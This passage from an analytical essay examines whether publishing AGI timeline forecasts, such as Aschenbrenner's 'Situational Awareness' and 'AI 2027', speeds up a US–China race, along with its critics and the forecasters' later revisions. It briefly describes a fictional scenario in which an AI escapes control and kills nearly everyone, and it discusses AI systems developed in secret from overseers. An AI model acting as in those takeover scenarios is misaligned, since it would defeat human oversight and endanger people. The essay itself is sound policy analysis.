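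Publicising a date while keeping the methods secret is consistent, and it is close to what Bostrom's 2017 article on openness suggested. But the date could still undermine the secrecy. Aschenbrenner calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese government probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to spy on American laboratories with full force, yet he announced on a public website that whoever built superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage. Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb went to President Roosevelt in a private letter that Albert Einstein signed. Aschenbrenner did expect visible leaps in AI to alert the Chinese government before long. If he was right, the essay ended China's inattention some months early, and it may have given the American government the same months to prepare.

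### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner's advice depends on his claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the technology that let a US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground war in 1991. He thinks even a few months' lead might be decisive. He also thinks China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

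Aschenbrenner dismisses an international AI safety treaty as "fanciful". Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. He argues that a country that broke an AI treaty for a few months might win outright, and that everyone would know this.

That leaves a large American lead as the main source of safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, but with a two-month lead it would be too afraid of China to stop. (In the race models described earlier, a wide gap is also safer than a close contest.) Once the United States had clearly won, it would offer China and others a share of the benefits in return for giving up their own projects.

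Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run the effort to build AGI, in what he calls "The Project", by analogy with the Manhattan Project. He says this claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and he admits that he would normally oppose so much government involvement. But he also recommends The Project, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options and arguing that, since it is inevitable, it should start early.

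### Futerman's securitisation argument

Some critics thought the essay would help cause what it predicted. One reader, who accepted much of the timeline and was already planning around it, felt that Aschenbrenner had told a story about when and how AGI would arrive in order to make it come true "via self-fulfilling prophecy".

Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, drew on securitisation theory in *Against Aschenbrenner*, which he posted in July 2024 as Deogin (2024). The theory holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this. Measures that would normally be unthinkable then seem justified. The number of deaths doesn't decide which issues get this treatment. In his example, a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, and nobody expects that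 country to bomb it. If a missile killed five, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

He then asks whose survival is supposed to be at stake. Leaders seek military strength and an advantage over rivals if a technology threatens the nation, but they have more reason to seek mutual restraint if it threatens humanity. The two framings conflict because a weapon that protects one nation may endanger everyone.

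Futerman cites as evidence a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears at the University of Toronto. Sears examined ten cases in which people presented something as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and studied three in detail. He found that these attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that the threat to humanity came first, and the national framing prevailed. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans had given theirs up. Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes.

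Futerman sees Aschenbrenner's essay as firmly focused on national security rather than on humanity as a whole. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity", and notes that the scenario Aschenbrenner says most keeps him awake is China or another adversary stealing a model. The count is a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner devotes a whole chapter to the danger of people losing control of superintelligence. Still, two of the three principles Aschenbrenner ends with are about American security and leadership.

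The last step in the argument is that experts help decide which framing wins, as atomic scientists and climate scientists both did, with mixed success. Futerman therefore thinks that people with inside knowledge of AI make a race more likely when they tell Washington that one is inevitable. A race may not even need a real competitor. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and the Cold War "missile gap" did not exist.

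Aschenbrenner's timeline could also be self-fulfilling, most clearly if private money ran out before AGI was built. Suppose AGI turns out to cost ten or a hundred times more than he expected. Only a government could then pay for it, and it would do so only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. If an essay persuaded officials of that, AGI would arrive earlier as a result.

Futerman also doubts that the United States would ever use its lead to work on safety, because officials who believe AI supremacy is necessary for survival would find reasons to keep going. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Futerman replies that a nuclear power that believed this would have a motive to attack before its rival finished building it. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", but he thinks a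 race is coming anyway.

One commenter objected that Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to deal with the threat, so part of his conclusion is true by definition. Futerman admitted that he had put the point badly and could imagine effective action without a humanity-wide framing. Governments may also have turned to the national framing in the cases where restraint was already hardest, which would reverse cause and effect. The ozone layer is a weaker parallel to AI than biological weapons are, because no country could win a war by destroying it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme, which is the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner fears.

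Futerman's best answer is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. An agreement in 1946 would have required one side to give up a weapon it already had, whereas today both sides could agree not to build something that neither is sure of getting first.

A national framing also affects who can take part in the discussion. Futerman warns that it would move decisions about AGI into the security establishment, where, as after 1945, officials could sideline scientists who worried about safety. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which had extended even to the vice-president, and suggested that the Senate confirm The Project's leaders. But under his plan most of the work would still happen in secure rooms, and the public would know less about AGI.

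### The inner circle and the money

The reader who complained of a self-fulfilling prophecy objected mainly to how the essay tried to persuade. In this reader's account, it told people that a small group of the smartest people believed its claims, that the group had bought chip shares long ago, that there was still money to be made and that the coolest people would end up working on The Project. Aschenbrenner does write that those with situational awareness bought Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC "much lower than you", and that prices were still nowhere near high enough. He opens his announcement of the series by saying that virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming. He ends the chapter on The Project with "See you in the desert, friends", an allusion to Los Alamos.

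Another reader replied that these were factual claims and that anyone who thought them false should explain why. The first reader responded with an imaginary conversation about a trading firm. A customer asks a worrying question about the firm's finances and hears that its engineers are insanely smart, that its recruits will be millionaires and that the market is bound to rise. These statements might all be true, but they don't answer the customer's question.

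Defenders can reply that the essay's claims may be true. This works well for the trends in computing, which outsiders can check, but much less well for the forecast of The Project. A forecast can come true because people acted on it, so its accuracy can't show that it was harmless.

A separate and more damaging critique was that if only a few hundred insiders understand what is coming, the author can attribute disagreement to ignorance without answering it. Some of the insiders also stood to gain financially. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described Aschenbrenner in June as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. An AI investor profits when others come to share his forecast, even if AGI never arrives. But unlike most people who publish timelines, he also loses money if the forecast is badly wrong.

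### A short timeline and a call to race

In August, *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, published a different objection. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warned of the danger of falsely convincing people responsible for national security that the stakes are existential. He argued that leaders who think the next few years will decide the nation's survival can justify almost anything. He cited the red scares and the domino theory, the fear that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

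He mainly disputed Aschenbrenner's predicted date. He argued that language models could not reason, that they invented facts, and that good training data might run out by about 2028. On a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43%, against a human average of 84%. These doubts looked much weaker by late 2026. He also asked AI companies to publish any secret breakthroughs that answered his objections so that others could test them, and that request was still relevant. Aschenbrenner thought companies should keep exactly those results secret.

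Kannegieter and Futerman, who are often cited together, disagree with different parts of the essay. Kannegieter accepted that nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers might be necessary if AGI were three years away. He thought that if it were ten years away, such steps would be unnecessary and there would be time for safety research and for building trust between countries. Futerman would oppose the race even if Aschenbrenner had the date right.

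| | Is AGI likely within a few years? | Should the United States race to build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes |
| Futerman | His argument doesn't depend on it | No |
| Kannegieter | No | No, because there is time |
| MIRI, January 2024 | Researchers' median was nine years | No, governments should agree to halt |

Aschenbrenner's case for a race depends on his forecast date and three further claims: that a short lead would be decisive, that China will compete hard, and that no agreement can hold. Ruth could publish her whole table and still reject all three. Critics who think the race is the mistake should therefore argue against those claims, since hiding the date would not refute them.

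The short timeline makes the race somewhat easier to defend, because diplomacy takes time. Futerman had some sympathy with this objection, but he pointed out that governments had drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan within about a year, and that even a temporary pause would allow more time for talks. The plan failed, however, so it shows only that governments can negotiate quickly.

One reader traced the dispute to a deeper disagreement about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it with perhaps six extra months of work at the critical moment. A lead of a year or two would leave enough time for that, but it would change little if the problem needs decades, as many of the people who want a halt believe.

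### Would officials have raced anyway?

One could argue in the essay's defence that officials would have reached the same view without it. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes an exercise that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, organised in the White House in 2022, two years before the essay. Officials from several agencies worked through how an AI arms race with China might go, from trade wars to real wars and possibly even the arrival of AGI. Futerman himself says that governments already tended to treat AI as a route to national supremacy, so he expected the national framing to spread more easily than his own.

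The exercise shows that officials had considered a race, but not that they had settled on one or thought AGI was three years away. An essay that made one scenario among several look certain could still have done harm.

Other readers defended the security framing because they thought nothing else would work. One became more sympathetic to Aschenbrenner over the summer of 2024 because Donald Trump looked likely to return to office, his running mate seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and Republicans might at least listen to national security officials. This reader wanted to brief those officials and did not necessarily want a Manhattan Project, but expected the briefings to lead to one more or less inevitably.

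Futerman replied that a poor outlook for global cooperation doesn't make a race the next best choice. Governments can set technical standards, test models and tighten security against theft through ordinary politics, without declaring that the nation's survival is at stake. He is right that these options exist, but the reader had questioned whether a government that felt no alarm would use them.

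### What happened after publication

The essay soon reached people close to government. Ivanka Trump, a White House adviser in her father's first term, shared it online. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might run and protect such a project, cites her post and says that people had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" with the essay. In a *Fortune* profile, Goldman (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." These are informed judgements that the essay changed what people in Washington talked about. Showing that it changed policy would require identifying a decision that an official made differently after reading it.

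At least one ordinary reader wrote that the essay had strongly shifted them towards a national security approach, and that Futerman's reply had left them "a little chastened".

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contained 32 recommendations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, with a role for the Pentagon. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that "China is racing towards AGI".

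Some readers saw the essay's influence in the commission's proposal, which came five months after Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would soon be asking whether it needed "an AGI Manhattan Project". The timing and the shared phrase are suggestive, but people had been using the comparison for years. The commission also defined AGI differently, as able to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Its recommendation named no year, so it could call for a race without committing to a short timeline. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation did not start a programme.

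The essay's link to Aschenbrenner's investment fund is much firmer. Kannegieter wrote in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars to invest on the essay's thesis. Goldman reported that the hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025. The essay clearly shaped how the fund invests and helped make its founder known, but the fund's growth doesn't show how much the argument persuaded investors and how much his contacts or results did. Nor does it show that AI developers got money they would otherwise have lacked. The whole fund equals 0.15% of the $1 trillion in total annual AI investment that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027.

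By 2026, readers could start to compare his forecast of an arms race with events. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May of that year, found his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The United States had loosened its controls on chip exports and companies had made commercial deals abroad, although he had expected governments to tighten restrictions. In another discussion that spring, one reader saw no sign of the race. A second thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but found little evidence that the Chinese state was pushing hard for AGI.

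This is modest evidence that the essay's predictions were not self-fulfilling. The essay was most likely to affect politics, but by then politics had matched Aschenbrenner's predictions less closely than computing trends had, and those trends were well under way before he wrote. However, his predicted window for The Project runs to 2028.

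## "AI 2027" and the case for public forecasts, 2025 to early 2026

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, another former OpenAI researcher published a forecast centered on 2027. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo had written "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that told the story of AI's next five years. It correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and he promised a sequel. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later and limited his public speculation. He still gave his median year in online comments, so readers mainly lacked the detailed story behind it. He left in mid-2024 and founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel.

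*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI learns to write code, then to do AI research, which speeds up its own improvement. China steals the model in early 2027. By the end of that year AI is much better than the best people at every mental task. An employee leaks a memo about warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months and, with some luck, keep control.

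In "AI 2027", the public learns of the danger from a leak. "AI 2027" also predicts that real companies will be secretive, and that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, partly because the most frightening capabilities will stay secret. If this is right, people who wait for visible evidence will get it very late, which is a reason to publish a forecast beforehand.

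### What the authors wanted

On its front page, "AI 2027" gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and denies being a recommendation. A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping that a prediction will bring itself about. "We emphatically are not doing this," the authors write, and they hope that what they describe never happens. Futerman and others had accused Aschenbrenner of helping to cause the race he predicted. The footnote answers that charge only on motive, because a minister who read the scenario could still respond by funding a crash programme.

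Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", described further aims to Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Many people had said that AI might take over, but he thought hardly anyone had worked through how it would happen. He also thought a concrete story would give critics something definite to reject and would reach more people, because AGI feels more real and pressing in a story than in an abstract argument.

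That last aim is in tension with accuracy. As Lifland says, every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, and readers remember details. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The authors wrote the hopeful ending partly because they feared a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

They also invited criticism and bets. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. One sceptic bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the authors' "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

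In an early alternative to the AI 2027 scenario, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the explosion in AI's abilities into the 2030s. The AI 2027 team responded by explaining why their own story was faster than their median forecast. Each of these events might have a 30% chance, they replied, so a story made up of the most likely events leaves them all out. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely story therefore includes none of these delays, even though at least one will probably happen.

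Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how few good alternatives followed, given how many people had read the original.

### Who read it

The scenario reached far more people than the AI Futures Project had expected. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched one podcast interview, according to the project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The project also ran a four-hour exercise in which players act out the months after a company builds a superhuman coder. Participants included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

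The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* was Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. The newspaper ran the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which gave no probability. When Douthat later interviewed Vance, the vice president said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

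People online drew opposite conclusions from this answer. One critic thought the scenario had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, and blamed the plot, which gets most of its drama from the race with China. In the critic's reading, Chinese AI always turns against its makers while American AI might not, so safety and an American victory look like the same goal. A defender replied that Washington had been competing with China for a decade, and that getting a vice president even to treat a pause as conceivable was an immensely good result for one piece of writing.

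The critic has a point about the emphasis, since Vance turned straight to China. But Douthat had raised both the pause and the arms race in his question, and nobody had asked Vance the same thing before he read the scenario. It is therefore unclear from his answer whether the scenario moved him towards caution, towards racing, or not at all. The exchange does show that a forecast published online can reach the top of a government within weeks.

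### Telling the government a date

By then two other warnings had reached Washington. In March 2025 the White House science office was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. The company asked the government to:

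- keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its own ability to test models for uses such as biological weapons;
- tighten export controls, including on the H20 chip that Nvidia sold to China;
- help AI companies protect their models from theft, with security clearances and classified channels to the intelligence agencies;
- aim for 50 extra gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027, since training a single leading model might then need five;
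- use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video;
- collect better data on how AI affects jobs and growth, and study what it might do to the tax base.

It also wanted officials to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models.

The letter used a short timeline to support both precautions and expansion, but only some of these requests depend on the date. A government that expected AGI in 2040 could still sensibly test models and collect data on jobs. The power target makes sense only if AI is about to grow enormously, and meeting it would help AI grow. Anthropic would also benefit from cheap electricity, federal customers and limits on Chinese rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* summed up the energy section with the Trump-style slogan "build, baby, build". The newsletter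 Transformer, in *What AI companies want from Trump*, called the safety requests "nothing particularly stringent".

The letter says powerful AI "could emerge" by then, while the public announcement on Anthropic's website says "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. The first phrase is compatible with a 15% chance and the second suggests more than 50%, and an official deciding how much to spend would have needed to know the number. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it could not tell which Anthropic meant, and that it expected events to have clearly falsified the prediction by the middle of 2027.

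Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, had no company to promote. After leaving office, he phoned the journalist Ezra Klein to warn him. In the interview that followed, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Buchanan said that systems fitting the term AGI would probably arrive within a few years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He disliked the term, and when Klein pressed him on its usual definition, AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, he was less sure that four years would be enough but expected something close to it. He said he had seen clear trend lines from inside the White House.

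Buchanan also argued that officials need to be told because private companies paid for modern AI, so the government does not understand it by default. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight, radar and the internet, so the government understood those technologies and could shape them.

Klein accepted the forecast and asked what to do about it. He complained that conversations about AI policy start with the claim that the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two or three years, and then become hazy. *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, reproduces the exchange in which Buchanan replied that someone can see AGI coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended chip controls as a way to gain time, and the AI Safety Institute as something the next administration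 could build on. He also wanted AI companies to improve their security and the United States to stay ahead of China.

Almost nobody was satisfied with Klein's interview. One reader argued that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action, so officials who responded so calmly could not have understood what they were saying. Timothy B. Lee gave his view in the title of his response for Understanding AI, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Marcus objected in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had sounded too certain that AGI was imminent. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited the interview as evidence that Washington had become the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI. In *The AGI Mythology*, it also argues that the prospect of AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm that existing AI does.

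These reactions show a weakness in the case for telling governments, which assumes that officials who hear the date will act, and in ways that help. Buchanan's humility is reasonable, because a detailed plan for technology nobody has seen could easily be wrong. But an official who hears "three years" without instructions will probably fall back on what the government already knows how to do, which in March 2025 was mostly competing with China.

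### When investors hear the date and ignore the danger

People who publish short timelines usually want to convey that AGI is near and that it is dangerous, but an investor can act on the first point and ignore the second. One commenter predicted that such an investor would pour "briefcases full of cash" into the AI race, which would make AGI arrive sooner and in worse conditions. Another, who thought AGI was imminent and that people should therefore stop building it, asked how to get anyone to listen to the conclusion as well as the prediction.

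A forecasting paper's corresponding author replied that they had worried about the same thing before publication but did not think it had happened. In the author's view, few people who really believed in short timelines were unafraid, and those who seemed unafraid usually took "short timelines" to mean only that AI companies would multiply their revenue by 100. The author added that venture capitalists who heard this version tended to fund small start-ups that build products on other companies' models, because almost none of these investors had enough money to invest in a leading AI company. The author had seen no jump in Nvidia's share price either.

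This testimony is useful, but it is far from ruling out an effect. Start-ups that build on a leading company's model pay that company to use it. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so a 0.1% rise in its value would be worth billions, but nobody could distinguish it from ordinary daily changes. The author also admitted that the investors who got in touch were a biased sample. Someone as rich as Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than a public paper can offer.

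"AI 2027" and the policy writer Anton Leicht had meanwhile been arguing about investors. Leicht thought that AI progress would slow down by itself as it became more important, partly because companies have to keep justifying their spending. In his view, technology companies and governments were betting on predictions. The bet would have to keep growing to reach superintelligence, and investors would demand more evidence as it grew. Companies would therefore need fast and successful sales to the public, which would take computing power away from research.

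The AI Futures Project replied that the explosive phase would last only about a year and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product.

The reply weakens the claim that public essays drive AI funding. If a company can raise all the money it needs by showing investors an unreleased model, those investors don't need to read a public scenario. Forecasters who kept quiet would then leave everyone except those investors uninformed.

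But this argument covers only the final year, when a company would have something astonishing to show. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, had no product to sell and raised money on what investors expected it to do. Some of their confidence surely came from its founders' reputations, and some may have come from a general belief that superintelligence was close, which public forecasts help to spread. So essays could matter most in the early years, when companies have little to demonstrate, and to investors who would never be invited to a private demonstration. By Leicht's argument, the essays' influence is also limited, because a forecast can't justify ever larger investments for long unless revenue follows.

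### A pause without a date

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In 2025 she argued that people worried about AI spent far too much time on timelines. She thought they had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that they should now be phoning their representatives. She argued that a pause makes sense whether AGI is three years away or twelve, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

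She had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. Others told her that a doctorate was obviously out of the question. She thought they were wrong to count only what they finished before the median forecast year for AGI, because a project does some good before it peaks and AGI may well arrive later than the median. She also found timelines a poor way to persuade people, since they cause panic and lead listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger.

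Commenters answered that the date affects many decisions, including hers. It determines whether the Trump administration or its successor will make the crucial choices, and so which party a campaigner should try to win over. It also affects whether donors should spend their money now. One reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who had warned that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore thought nobody could time a campaign that precisely. She replied that a frightening accident would help the case for a pause mainly among people who had already heard of the idea.

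Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different levels of precision. One commenter thought it mattered whether AGI was 2, 5 or 20 years away, or much further, but finer distinctions rarely mattered. If Ruth, the invented forecaster, moves her median from 2031 to 2033, a senator has no reason to vote differently on a pause, but a senator who thinks AGI is 40 years away might reasonably put the pause off. Most people in government had not accepted even the rough forecast, and several commenters thought detailed forecasting had helped to change that.

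Elmore's argument is therefore mainly against fussing over revisions. She explicitly exempted "AI 2027", which she considered useful for outreach and much more than a timeline.

### The year in the title

Kokotajlo and Lifland began drafting "AI 2027" in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. Lifland told Filan that moving the story by a year would by then have required a lot of rewriting, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They kept 2027 in the title and put their later medians in a footnote. Over the next twelve months, both moved their medians later and then earlier again.

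| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Criticism contributed to Lifland's first revision. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of one of the forecasting models released with the scenario. In one version of that model, the length of task that AI can handle becomes infinite by a fixed date, however weak the AI is at the start. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already joked that the model would get from "a sloth with an abacus" to AGI within a few years. Lifland and his coauthors conceded that they had built this part quickly and crudely, though they said they had relied more on a second model. They also admitted that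 a graph they had shared was unrepresentative. Lifland told Filan that he accepted some of titotal's technical points but rejected the argument that such forecasting had little value.

The episode supports the argument that publishing a forecast lets people check it. Outsiders found real faults within three months, and one author moved his median by two years partly because of those faults. But titotal suspected that the scenario had spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Most of the million visitors presumably never heard about the corrections, and they may have trusted the date more because it had a model behind it.

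That summer Kokotajlo wrote online that his timelines had lengthened by about a year. One reader joked that if the trend continued, everything would be fine. Another asked whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions, given how quickly they had changed. He answered that the team had finished the draft in December 2024 and that the front page had mentioned the longer median timelines from the start.

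In November 2025 he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, nearly eight months after publication, the team added a paragraph to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

In December the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which gave later dates, and the press treated the change as a retreat. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The magazine *Inc.* said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Comparing the old modal year with a new median made a delay of about two and a half years look like three and a half. The project also complained that some articles mistook Lifland's later forecast for Kokotajlo's,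 because its website displayed Lifland's numbers by default. It accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new modal year.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. AI had scored 74.5% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year, but its valuation had reached $500 billion four months late. If the scenario had set off a rush of investment, the valuation would more likely have run ahead of the revenue, but this is weak evidence because many other things affect both.

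At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The authors thought a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely because they expected growth in computing power to slow.

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. Counting each prediction equally, instead of grouping them by subject, would have given a mean of 75%, although they thought this a worse measure. They also found an error in the original graph of how long a task AI could complete. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but slightly ahead of the model's actual prediction, so the graph wrongly made progress look slower than forecast. By July 2026 more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%.

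By April 2026 the forecast timelines were getting shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is mainly about an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of programming task that AI could handle was doubling about every four months, faster than they had thought. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed them, and the company's coding tool was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions".

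Supporters see these revisions as what honest forecasters do when the evidence changes. The revisions also fit Elmore's complaint, since nobody could sensibly have rewritten a policy after each one. Throughout the year, however, Kokotajlo's median was never more than about five years away. An official who had heard "quite possibly within five years, and nobody knows" in April 2025 would have had no reason to think the forecast had failed, while one who had heard "2027" would have seen the forecast move later and then part of the way back.

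Some allies thought the title had been a mistake from the start. Yudkowsky wrote that he shook his head when he saw it, because it would sacrifice credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Kokotajlo's own first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight he preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though the web address proposed for that version also included 2027. Someone else who had influenced the project said that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so others can correct them if it doesn't arrive.

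Lifland told Filan that the title had made readers focus on the date more than the team expected. He thought many of them had still learned something true, that AGI could come quickly. Fewer people might have learned this if the title had been less memorable.

One commenter thought the timelines in "AI 2027" were too short but told its authors not to worry about the title. If AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, the commenter argued, nobody will hold the title against them, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected them from criticism.

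## Company evidence and insiders' warnings, 2026

"AI 2027" had to estimate from outside the AI companies how much AI was speeding up AI research. The companies could measure this themselves, using models that nobody else had seen. As AI did more of the research, these measurements became some of the best evidence about timelines. The argument then moved from whether outsiders should publish forecasts to whether companies should disclose what they know.

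### The case against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo argued for disclosure in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard about it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this gap while they used the system to build stronger ones, because publicity could cause a backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead to a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He thought the company would tell the White House, partly to protect itself, and that a president who already knew might see a whistleblower as a traitor.

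Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would cause an intense race that somebody careless might win. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, but Stalin's spies knew about it. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps information from people who might object. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in his view, and an announcement could still make some rivals speed up if they are not already racing as hard as they can.

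He proposed a compromise that would show the public what the latest systems can do without giving terrorists the model weights. Companies would:

- publish their best internal results once their models passed a set score on certain tests;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally;
- publish a "safety case" explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval.

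In October 2025 Sam Altman disclosed OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company might "totally fail", but that being open about the goals was in the public interest because of their potential impact.

The announcement showed officials what OpenAI was spending its money to achieve, and it gave rivals almost no help in building the same thing. But a target is not a forecast, since managers often set targets they have only a 30% chance of meeting. Altman gave no probability of meeting this one, and no measurements that would let outsiders judge whether the company was on course.

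### What METR measured at Anthropic

Companies published some measurements, but they were hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, since counting lines of code ignores their quality. Staff surveys had a similar problem. Anthropic's researchers said that a model called Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, judged such a survey weak evidence. It also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risks of automated research.

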